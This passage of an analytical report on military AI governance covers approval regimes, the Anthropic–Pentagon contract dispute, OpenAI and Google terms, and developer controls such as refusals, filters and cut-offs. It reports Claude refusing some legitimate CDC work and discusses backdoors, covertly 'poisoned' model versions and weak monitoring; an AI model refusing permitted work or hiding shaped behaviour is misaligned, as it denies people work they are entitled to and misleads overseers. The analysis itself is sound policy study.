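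Moving a model between services creates the opposite problem, too much repeated testing. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an Air Force model that predicts aircraft engine faults, which the Navy adapts to monitor ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would not have to read the Air Force's evidence, and the model would have to be tested from scratch. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, says that getting an authority to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three of the services he studied, while the Pentagon's target for new models is 30 days. But he accepts that some new work is unavoidable. A model trained on the Navy's sonar recordings is of no use to the Army without training on Army data, and the Pentagon's test manual requires the government to test with data independent of the contractor's training data.

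A sensible test for re-approval is whether the evidence behind the old approval still covers what the model is doing. A minor retraining that passes tests on old and new data could then go ahead within days, while a move to another climate would need new evidence. It is harder to notice when the old evidence no longer applies. The Navy noticed because its vehicles kept reporting mines that were not there. But suppose the brigade moves to a region where bakeries receive flour at night to avoid shelling. The site-ranking model would rank bakeries higher, and the ranking would look as convincing as before unless someone checked what was inside the buildings.

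### The Ukrainian volunteers

A July 2022 news article described a Ukrainian army unit that used computer vision to find camouflaged enemy targets. Two volunteer software engineers had built the system and got it to the front within weeks. They worked directly with the unit and kept improving the system based on the soldiers' feedback. In its study of Pentagon AI programmes, CSIS contrasts this speed with the Pentagon's, where even software without AI routinely takes years.

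The soldiers gained a tool they valued while they still needed it, and they could ask its makers for changes. They also knew what the enemy's camouflage looked like that month far better than any distant test office did. These are large benefits for a country under invasion, and delaying the tool for a year of testing would also have led to deaths.

CSIS does not report how often the system was wrong, whether a lawyer reviewed it, how the engineers secured it or who in the army gave permission. Some of these checks may have taken place, but two people working at that speed are unlikely to have done much formal testing. Soldiers' feedback can replace some of that testing, since they will notice and complain if the software marks a bush as a tank. They are less likely to learn that it missed a tank, or that a target artillery destroyed from many kilometres away was a farmer's tractor under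 a net. Security is a separate worry, because an enemy who got into the system might learn where the unit was looking or even hide vehicles from it.

The type of output also matters. A detector marks part of an image, which a soldier can check again before anyone fires. The brigade's site ranking combines many sources and is much harder to check by eye. A commander could reasonably accept an untested detector as an extra check but refuse an untested ranking. The justification also weakens as a tool spreads, because soldiers in another unit may not know its quirks or how to contact the engineers.

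Strict central approval can drive units towards this kind of informal adoption. One person told CSIS that an official who authorises software risks more career damage by wrongly approving it than by wrongly rejecting it. Even getting permission to install TensorFlow, a free and widely used toolkit for building AI models, on a Pentagon network may take months. A unit that expects such a wait has a reason not to ask, and if it doesn't ask, no official can classify the tool.

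### The British rules: approval by risk

JSP 936 applies to both weapons and decision aids, so it avoids much of the argument about the two. It covers, for example, software that recognises objects in surveillance images and tools that develop courses of action for commanders. It excludes such things as ordinary search engines, and office tools whose output carries little risk. Teams must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by combining the likelihood of harm with its impact, and the rating determines who approves that use.

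| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or other defence organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision to its normal business processes |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The ministry's second permanent under-secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

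A British brigade's site-ranking model would therefore need approval even if it only advised. Teams must repeat the assessment when a material change in the system's scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. If the cell started using a ranking meant for planning drone flights to nominate targets, that would be a strong reason for a new rating. When the context of use changes, the ministry also requires a new check of how humans exercise control and who is accountable.

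The weak point is that JSP 936 bases the level of approval on residual risk, which is what remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A model that helps choose targets might rate as severe without safeguards. If the team lists "an analyst reviews every site" as a safeguard and assumes that the review works, the rating may fall to moderate, and the approval then stays within the service. The assumption that a human will catch the error can therefore keep the project from someone senior who might have questioned that assumption. The policy partly offsets this by singling out AI in "kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force, for special attention. But even these projects go to the ministry's central AI policy unit only if the risk rating is high enough.

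Courtney proposes three tiers for the Pentagon, with a 15-day review for intelligence analysis aids and the fullest testing for targeting. Any such scheme depends on how officials classify borderline systems. The site-ranking model, for example, could fall into either category, depending on how the cell uses it in a given week.

JSP 936 also requires each defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system passes from developers to an operational command, the command's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board must send the second permanent under-secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

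These officers have a narrower job than their title suggests. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 organisations have appointed one to make sure that procedures and routes for escalating problems exist. The officers do not test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for deploying them. Project teams manage most risks locally and pass the larger ones upwards. If the ranking leads a British unit to bomb a bakery's depot, the senior officer can be asked whether the organisation had a proper procedure, but somebody else will have judged the model good enough.

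The ministry describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage", and JSP 936 came with a note calling it in many ways an "aiming point". The British rules are therefore better evidence of how a risk-based system could work than of how well one works in practice.

### The Marine Corps procedure: approval for new tools

The US Marine Corps has a procedure for units that want an AI tool of their own. Semper Admin Portal's *AI Governance and Approval*, a plain-language guide to Marine Corps orders issued up to July 2026, sets it out in six steps:

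1. The unit identifies a problem and an AI tool that might solve it.
2. It contacts the service data office, which works under the Deputy Commandant for Information, the officer with central authority over generative AI in the Marine Corps.
3. It documents the problem, the tool, the data and their classification, the security arrangements and how the tool would work with other systems. It must also explain why tools the Marine Corps has already approved cannot do the job.
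4. A working group on AI may review the request and make a recommendation.
5. The deputy commandant approves the request, approves it with conditions such as a security review, or refuses it.
6. The unit introduces the tool on the terms of the approval, with continuing oversight.

The unit must get approval before it starts to develop or buy the tool. The Marine Corps can then stop a bad idea early and prevent several units from paying for the same software. The deputy commandant also authorises Marine Corps IT systems, so a unit does not have to persuade two separate offices.

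The guide's list of paperwork for step three covers security and compatibility, but not test results, error rates or the people a wrong answer might harm. Reviewers may ask for this information, since the deputy commandant must also enforce the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles. But a unit could complete every item on the list without showing that its tool gives correct answers.

The procedure also depends on whether the tool is new, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a use is. A chatbot from a new supplier would clearly need approval, even if it were only for writing leave forms. Marines need no separate approval to use platforms in the standard set, which includes GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, and the Maven Smart System. Other previously authorised tools are exempt only "within their approved purpose", a condition the guide does not attach to the standard platforms.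 Elsewhere, however, the guide tells units to contact the deputy commandant's office when they integrate AI into an operational workflow or an intelligence task. A cell that began to draw target nominations from a standard platform could therefore cite the guide to argue either that it needed approval or that it did not.

The rules are clearer for a home-made tool like the Ukrainian detector. The guide tells units to contact the deputy commandant's office before they develop their own classifier, and under the July 2026 message they must also consult the AI working group and the manager responsible for that area of work. These consultations could give a unit security advice and test data that two engineers at the front would lack. But the guide sets no deadline for a decision and provides no faster route for a unit already in combat, so two Marines with the same idea might wait for permission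 to begin for as many weeks as the Ukrainians took to build their system.

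## Limits a developer writes into the contract

A unit with every internal approval may still lack the developer's permission, because developers usually supply models on terms that forbid certain uses. Anthropic says in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its lawsuits against the Pentagon, that it has never offered any customer a model without such terms. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove these terms from its AI contracts.

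### Who interprets the limit, and who can act on a breach

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids certain uses of a developer's model. An any-lawful-use clause (some texts say "all lawful uses") lets the government use the model for any purpose the law allows. Both set limits, since even under an any-lawful-use clause the government may not use the model to break the law. They differ in who interprets the limit and who can act when somebody crosses it.

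Suppose the developer of the site-ranking model forbids its use to attack targets that no person has reviewed. The integrator then connects the ranking to armed drones that attack without this review, senior officials approve the weapon under Directive 3000.09, and Pentagon lawyers find it lawful. The force has still broken the contract, and the developer can tell this from the terms and complain, end the contract or sue. If the contract instead allowed any lawful use, the developer would have grounds for complaint only if the strikes were illegal. Pentagon lawyers would judge that first, often from classified facts, and a court would review their judgment only if someone with the right to sue brought a case.

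A usage restriction may be hard for a developer to enforce in practice, because the developer first has to find out about a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's restrictions on military use as a purely contractual limit. The company could not enforce them technically, and it could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Its agreement on the restrictions was with the partners whose platforms gave the Pentagon access to Claude, so its most direct claim over a breach might have been against a partner, not the Pentagon.

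A term that nobody can enforce may still change behaviour, because officials often keep to a contract even when the other side isn't watching. The Pentagon was determined to remove Anthropic's restrictions, which suggests that its officials took them seriously.

The Department of War made the any-lawful-use clause its standard in its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. The memorandum ordered the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to put such language into any contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). It also requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It contains no sample wording for the clause and no definition of "lawful", and it leaves open whether officials had to reopen existing contracts. By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted such terms,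 according to Fortune (2026).

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic's restrictions were already looser for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the company allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, its chief executive, Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract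 language with Under Secretary Emil Michael.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that could weaken as models improved. Anthropic said publicly that it had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted.

His main argument about surveillance concerned the law. Anthropic believed that AI had changed what surveillance of Americans could achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A better model would not remove this objection, and might strengthen it by making surveillance cheaper. The company worried about reliability here too, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also told the court in a declaration that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply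 held values", so its position did not depend only on what Claude could do at the time.

The Pentagon's main argument was that the law should set the limits on the armed forces and a supplier should not add to them. Michael asked Anthropic in an email to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses. In a memorandum of 2 March, he objected that the company's terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". That description is accurate, since a usage restriction that prohibited only illegal acts would be redundant.

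Michael also objected that the limits could delay an operation. According to his later declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He described this as a demand to approve decisions within the operational chain. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict that chain other than through its usage policies, and Anthropic said publicly that operational decisions were not any company's business. Both sides may have been describing the same proposal honestly, because agreeing to consider exceptions is a concession for a developer whose contract prohibits a use outright, while a commander under attack would see only a requirement to call a company before using his own equipment.

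The parties discussed wording that might have dealt with this worry. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said in a sworn declaration that the company had offered to state in the contract that it had no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The prohibitions would have stayed in place, and Anthropic could still have complained of a breach afterwards, or left, but it could not have claimed a right to stop an operation.

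### A question to a contractor

Michael also complained in his memorandum that, during active military operations, Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of its technology that the existing terms clearly permitted. In a declaration of 17 March, he said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplies software for military operations.

The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, had a moral or legal concern, or meant something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection before the government acted against the company.

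The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld one of the Pentagon's two findings that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. If this was the same episode, Anthropic did much more than ask a question, and the evidence is hard to reconcile with Michael's own description of the use as clearly permitted. Steptoe is a law firm summarising the opinion, so the court's own words may be more qualified.

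As the episode illustrates, a developer that cannot see how the military uses its model has to ask someone whether that use complies with the contract's restrictions, and the contractor that runs the system is an obvious choice. But the Pentagon may take even an innocent question as a sign that the developer is about to withdraw. The contract could name an official to answer such questions and allow the developer to ask them only after an operation. This would protect the operation, but the developer might learn of a breach too late to prevent harm.

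### The ultimatum, and the email that followed

Amodei and other Anthropic representatives met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February 2026. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

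Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The January memorandum had given officials until July to put the new language into contracts, so Anthropic's deadline was more than four months earlier than the general one.

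Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's work to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation.

The negotiation nevertheless went on for several more days. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". He had taken the word "unlawful" out of a section on bulk collection of data, and the only other change he required was to replace "only as permitted under" in Anthropic's draft with "in accordance with".

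Michael's deletion was a real concession, because a promise not to carry out bulk collection goes further than the law, while a promise not to carry out unlawful bulk collection only repeats it. The remaining phrase could also matter. If the Pentagon may act "only as permitted under" certain laws, it arguably has to find a law that allows what it wants to do. If it must act "in accordance with" them, it may be enough that none of them forbids it. The two phrases have the same effect where a law clearly permits or forbids an activity, but they may differ where no law covers it, and Amodei argued that the law barely addressed surveillance with AI. The parties never signed the draft.

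### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). After critics complained that the first version still allowed surveillance, OpenAI added stricter language on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not formally signed it. OpenAI's later text presents the new wording as part of the agreement.

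Google signed its deal on 27 April. It told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026) that it had amended an existing Pentagon contract and would provide access through an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model. The wording of Google's limits is less certain than OpenAI's because it comes from press accounts of a report by The Information, including those in The Decoder and Tom's Hardware.

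| Subject | OpenAI, from its published text | Google, from press reports |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with commercially acquired personal data | The system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance |
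| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The system is not intended for them "without appropriate human oversight" |
| Objecting or withdrawing | OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms | Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions |
| Safety settings | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over them | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

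OpenAI's public position on weapons is stricter than its contract language. One of the company's stated red lines is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract prohibits the technology from directing them independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to select each target, so the clause may forbid little that the Pentagon would otherwise allow. OpenAI also relies on hosting the model in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on the weapon itself. That is a technical claim, and the contract clause alone would not keep the model out of such a weapon.

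The clause is also weak because the Pentagon writes its own policy and can change it. OpenAI says later changes would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". The published extracts only partly support this. They give the date of Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If a revised directive required less human control, OpenAI could argue that the old standard still applied, and the Pentagon could argue that the undated phrase meant current policy. Another part of the contract may settle this. The question now has practical importance because President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026.

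Google's limits are weaker still if the reported wording is right. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, says the statement of intention has no legal weight, according to The Decoder. On his reading, the Pentagon could use Google's model, Gemini, for domestic mass surveillance without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, says "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

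Google's lack of a veto is a less serious defect than Turner suggests, since Anthropic had also offered to disclaim one. But Anthropic would still have had two firm prohibitions as grounds for complaint, whereas Google has a statement of intention. If Bullock is right about that statement, Google has little to complain about unless the use is illegal.

Google can still refuse to do particular work itself. According to Tom's Hardware, it pulled out in February of a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. That decision kept Google's engineers off the project, but it did not limit what the Pentagon may do with Gemini.

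Competition helps to explain why most suppliers accepted such broad terms. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called it a priority to avoid depending on a single supplier. A developer that insists on a limit has less leverage when several rivals offer similar models without it. Fortune notes that Google can also cite the legal and business risks of refusing, which were clear by April from how Anthropic had been treated.

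### Commercially bought data about citizens

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, a company that collects personal data and resells it. The records cover two million people in the United States and identify each phone by a code, not a name. The office asks a language model to find every phone that was at any of twenty addresses linked to suspected foreign agents, work out where its owner lives, and write a short profile of the owner's habits. The office's lawyers conclude that it needs no warrant because it bought the records on the open market.

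US law on such purchases is unsettled, but the lawyers may be right. The model also lets the office profile thousands of phones, where a team of analysts might once have studied a few dozen. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged this kind of gap after the first version of his company's agreement appeared. TechRadar quoted him as saying that it had left questions open about new ways AI might "enable legal surveillance".

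Anthropic's restriction would probably cover the project, because it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans even if the law allowed it. The office could answer that it was looking for foreign agents and that the Americans in the data were incidental. The parties would then have to argue about what "mass surveillance" means, but the Pentagon could not win simply by proving that the purchase was legal. Anthropic would have difficulty finding out about the project, since it could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

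OpenAI's original clause was poorly suited to the case. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", consistent with the Fourth Amendment (which protects people against unreasonable searches), surveillance statutes and the Pentagon's own directives. The office could argue that its search was constrained because it was limited to twenty addresses, and that information on sale to anyone was no longer private. If those laws and directives allowed the project, the clause arguably did too.

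The March amendment is a large improvement, because it names the practice. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". If the office set out to profile named citizens, the clause would plainly apply. The project with twenty addresses is harder:

- The prohibition covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance. The office could say that it meant to monitor foreign agents, even though it knew that most of the phones belonged to Americans.
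- It covers "personal or identifiable" information. The codes are not names, but the model's first task is to work out where each owner lives, so this defence would be weak.
- It begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws". The Pentagon could argue that lawful surveillance therefore falls outside it. OpenAI could reply that the mention of purchased data would then have almost no effect, since the point of naming it was to cover purchases the law might allow.

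OpenAI has the better argument on the last two points, and the dispute over intention could go either way. The contract might also exclude the office. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement, but this assurance appears in OpenAI's explanation and not in the two clauses it quotes. An intelligence cell inside an ordinary military command also might not count as an intelligence agency. The Intercept (2026) found the company's messages about the deal muddled.

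Google's reported terms would do little to stop the project. If the project is lawful, the general permission covers it, and the statement about mass surveillance may not bind the Pentagon. The statement is also ambiguous, because the phrase "without appropriate human oversight" may apply only to autonomous weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the system would be unsuitable for mass surveillance only if nobody supervised it, and the office has analysts who read the profiles.

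The contract could prohibit the project more plainly by forbidding any analysis of purchased data that produces profiles of more than a stated number of people in the United States, whatever its purpose and even if it is lawful. The Pentagon would have good reason to resist, because such a rule might also block a search for a real spy. But both sides would know what they had agreed to, and neither would need to prove what an analyst intended.

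### Who may inspect, modify or retrain the model

An any-lawful-use clause lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose, but it doesn't settle whether the Pentagon may inspect or change the model. That depends on licence rights, the permissions a developer gives over intellectual property it still owns. One licence may let a force run the model and nothing more. Another may also let staff inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or records of its training. Wider licences let the force modify the model, retrain it on military data, or hire another company to do so.

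These rights affect how long a developer keeps its influence. Suppose the site-ranking model needs retraining because the brigade has moved. If the force has the weights and the right to change them, it can retrain the model itself or pay a competitor to do it. If it has only the right to run the model, it must go back to the developer, who can ask for a new usage restriction in return for the update. A force with the right to modify a model could also try to train the model to stop refusing requests, which might leave the developer's limits only in the contract.

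According to *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026), the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it the rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems "with or without their participation". In August 2025 it published a strategy guide to help its contracting officers obtain such rights and avoid the difficulties of earlier purchases. Within five months it was in dispute with Anthropic over the uses of an AI system, whereas the guide had addressed changes to such systems. A contracting officer could win generous terms on modification and still get poor terms on use, or the reverse.

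The Department of War memorandum of January 2026 told programme managers to obtain interfaces and documentation good enough for outside companies to connect their products "without prime contractor support". This should make it easier to replace one model with another, and so somewhat reduce the department's dependence on suppliers. It would not let anyone inspect or retrain the model itself.

Google is reportedly required to adjust its safety settings on request, so a government can get some changes without having the right to make them itself. Google keeps the model's weights and makes the changes. OpenAI has kept the decision over its own safety settings, so the Pentagon would have to persuade the company or switch suppliers.

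A legal right to retrain a model is also of limited use unless the force has the weights, suitable data, enough computing power and engineers who understand the model. A service's own staff might be able to retrain a small image detector. But the Pentagon could hold every legal right to a model like Claude and still depend on the company that trained it.

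## Control built into the model and its hosting

To enforce a usage restriction, the developer needs a technical means of stopping the forbidden use, or at least of detecting it. Whether it has one depends largely on whether it runs the model on its own servers or has handed over a copy for a closed military network.

| Technical means | What it can do | If the customer runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
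| Refusals learned in training | Make the model decline a request | Still works, unless somebody retrains the model |
| Filters around the model | Block a prompt or an answer | Works only while the customer leaves it on |
| Monitoring of use | Reveal patterns across many requests | The developer learns only what the customer shares |
| Hosting | Let the host control access, filters and logs | The customer has this control |
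| Replacement by a new version | Change what the model can do and what it refuses | The customer decides whether to install it |
| Cutting off service | End the use | The developer can stop updates and support, but the copy keeps running |

Many arrangements fall between the two extremes. A cloud company may own the servers and a government agency may decide who can reach them, which can leave the developer without access. US defence and intelligence agencies got Claude through a cloud cleared for secret data, but Anthropic cannot access the copies the Pentagon uses. Cloud hosting gives the developer control only if the developer also runs the software around the model.

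### Refusals travel with the model

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on requests it should decline as well as requests it should answer. This training changes the model's weights, so the model still refuses on a sealed network with no connection to the developer, and an integrator can't simply switch the refusals off.

Refusals are limited because the model has only the text and data it receives. A request to rank forty sites by likely military use is the same whether an analyst will check the list or an armed drone will act on it. The developer could train the model to decline any request that mentions attacking without human review, but the integrator doesn't need to mention it. Training a model to refuse can also make it decline harmless work, because dangerous and professional requests may use the same words.

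The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into this second problem in 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the CDC was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government so that the agency could use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. Anthropic says it acted promptly, but during its negotiations with the Pentagon the following winter, it still described the problem as "almost resolved".

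Government lawyers cited the episode repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. It is poor evidence of bad intent, since the court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. But it does show that built-in refusals can unintentionally interrupt a government agency's legitimate work. The CDC could wait for a fix, but an intelligence cell that met an unexpected refusal an hour before a planned strike would have to do the work by hand.

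The Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic has supplied for national security users since March 2025, so the CDC's experience does not show how often Claude refused military requests. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

### Filters and monitoring

A filter is separate software, often a smaller model called a classifier, that checks prompts or answers for signs of a forbidden use. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker version, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block the prompt or affect the answer. Anthropic has no access to the scores. If a user asked Claude Gov for something Anthropic's terms forbade,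 the prompt might receive a high score, but only a refusal by the model itself would prevent an answer. Pentagon or contractor staff with access to the scores could act on them, but that would give them control rather than the developer.

Anthropic also cannot see the prompts, which matters most for surveillance. If the office in the last section that bought phone location records asks a model to work out where one phone's owner lives, the request may look like ordinary intelligence work. Only somebody who can see that the office has asked the same thing about thousands of phones can tell that it may be carrying out mass surveillance. A refusal learned in training is badly suited to catching this if the office sends each request separately. The developer would need records of use across many conversations, and those are the records a customer is least likely to hand over when the work is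 classified.

### Drift, hidden behaviour and changes in mid-operation

In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon assumed that the company had far more technical control than this. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in his memorandum of 2 March 2026 that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the court that such interference was "reasonably likely" before or during an operation.

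Anthropic replied with a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, who said that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed on the Pentagon's systems. The government offered no contrary evidence and relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing in its own arguments. In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim about interference during operations and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

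| The Pentagon's claim | What the court's findings support |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation | Unsupported. Anthropic has no technical means of doing so |
| Claude could drift as Anthropic introduced new data | Unsupported for a deployed copy, which does not change |
| Claude could contain backdoors | Unsupported. The Pentagon's record describes no way in which one would work |
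| Claude could contain hidden biases | Possible in any large language model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models |
| Anthropic could supply a "poisoned" new version | Many suppliers could in principle do this. The court found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would |

A static copy of a model can still become less accurate when its surroundings change, as the Navy's mine-hunting model did. The Pentagon would then have to get a newly trained version from Anthropic.

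A static model can also surprise its users. Claude might refuse a type of request that nobody tried in testing, and the first such refusal could come during an operation. This would look to the commander much like interference by Anthropic, although nobody there had intervened. The evidence about vendor access does not rule out this risk, and only testing with realistic requests is likely to reduce it.

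The government's claim about poisoned versions was that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behaviour to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. Such changes would remain in the model after deployment. A developer also shapes behaviour in advance when it trains a model to refuse requests, so the difference is whether it tells the customer. Testers can find an open refusal by sending the relevant prompts, but slightly worse rankings for uses the developer disliked would be much harder to detect. The court had no evidence that Anthropic had done or planned anything like this, and the same suspicion could apply to any company that replaced it. Whether shaping a model in this way could count as "manipulating" a system under supply chain law is a separate legal question.

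Anthropic can't force a new version on the Pentagon, which tests each one before accepting it. The company can withhold a better version. This puts gradual pressure on the Pentagon as its rivals improve their models, but it doesn't stop an imminent strike.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company that hosts a service can stop it while the customer is still using it. Microsoft did this in September 2025 to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which intercepts communications. The unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

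Microsoft's first review missed the problem. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see into software that customers ran on their own servers, or into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

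The withdrawal began with an investigation that the Guardian published on 6 August with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinian civilians' intercepted calls on Azure. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carried a later Guardian report, the system collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources said it held up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Netherlands. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*, Microsoft had told the Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store. Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

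In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported "elements of" the Guardian's report, including evidence that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. Smith said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

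Anthropic had no technical means of seeing what the Pentagon did with Claude. Microsoft had committed not to look at its customer's content, which left it similarly uninformed. A host can tell from billing records that a customer stores an enormous amount of data and pays for translation, but not whose conversations the customer is translating. Microsoft could cut off the service within days of deciding to, but it depended on journalists to learn how the customer was using it.

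The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, so the destination is unconfirmed. If the account of the move is right, the unit lost some tools and storage because of Microsoft's decision but kept the recordings.

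The possible link to targeting is also unresolved. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) cites the media investigation's sources within Unit 8200, who said the authorities had used the calls to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza. Microsoft's reviewers could not confirm or rule this out without looking at the data or the unit's work. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, left the findings unchanged. It says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but does not name those services. The digital rights group EFF had complained about this omission in May. Without knowing which services were disabled, it is hard to judge how much the cut-off hindered the unit.

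Lawfare, a publication on national security law, said the case showed that private companies may hold "kill switches" over state surveillance. Microsoft did have the power that the Pentagon wrongly attributed to Anthropic. But the unit had time to copy its data, and the ministry had other suppliers. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that defence computing units have since moved large parts of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Those two companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep government and security data out of foreign regulators' reach. A force that fears a cut-off has good reason to prefer such terms, which may leave its next supplier with less control than Microsoft had.

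A cut-off can also do more harm than the developer intends. If the brigade used one hosted model both to rank targets and to warn of rockets aimed at its own camp, blocking the whole account would stop the warnings too. Microsoft disabled only specified services and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. A developer can be this selective only if it can tell one use from another, which again requires information about what the customer is doing.

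### OpenAI's safeguards and its stationed engineers

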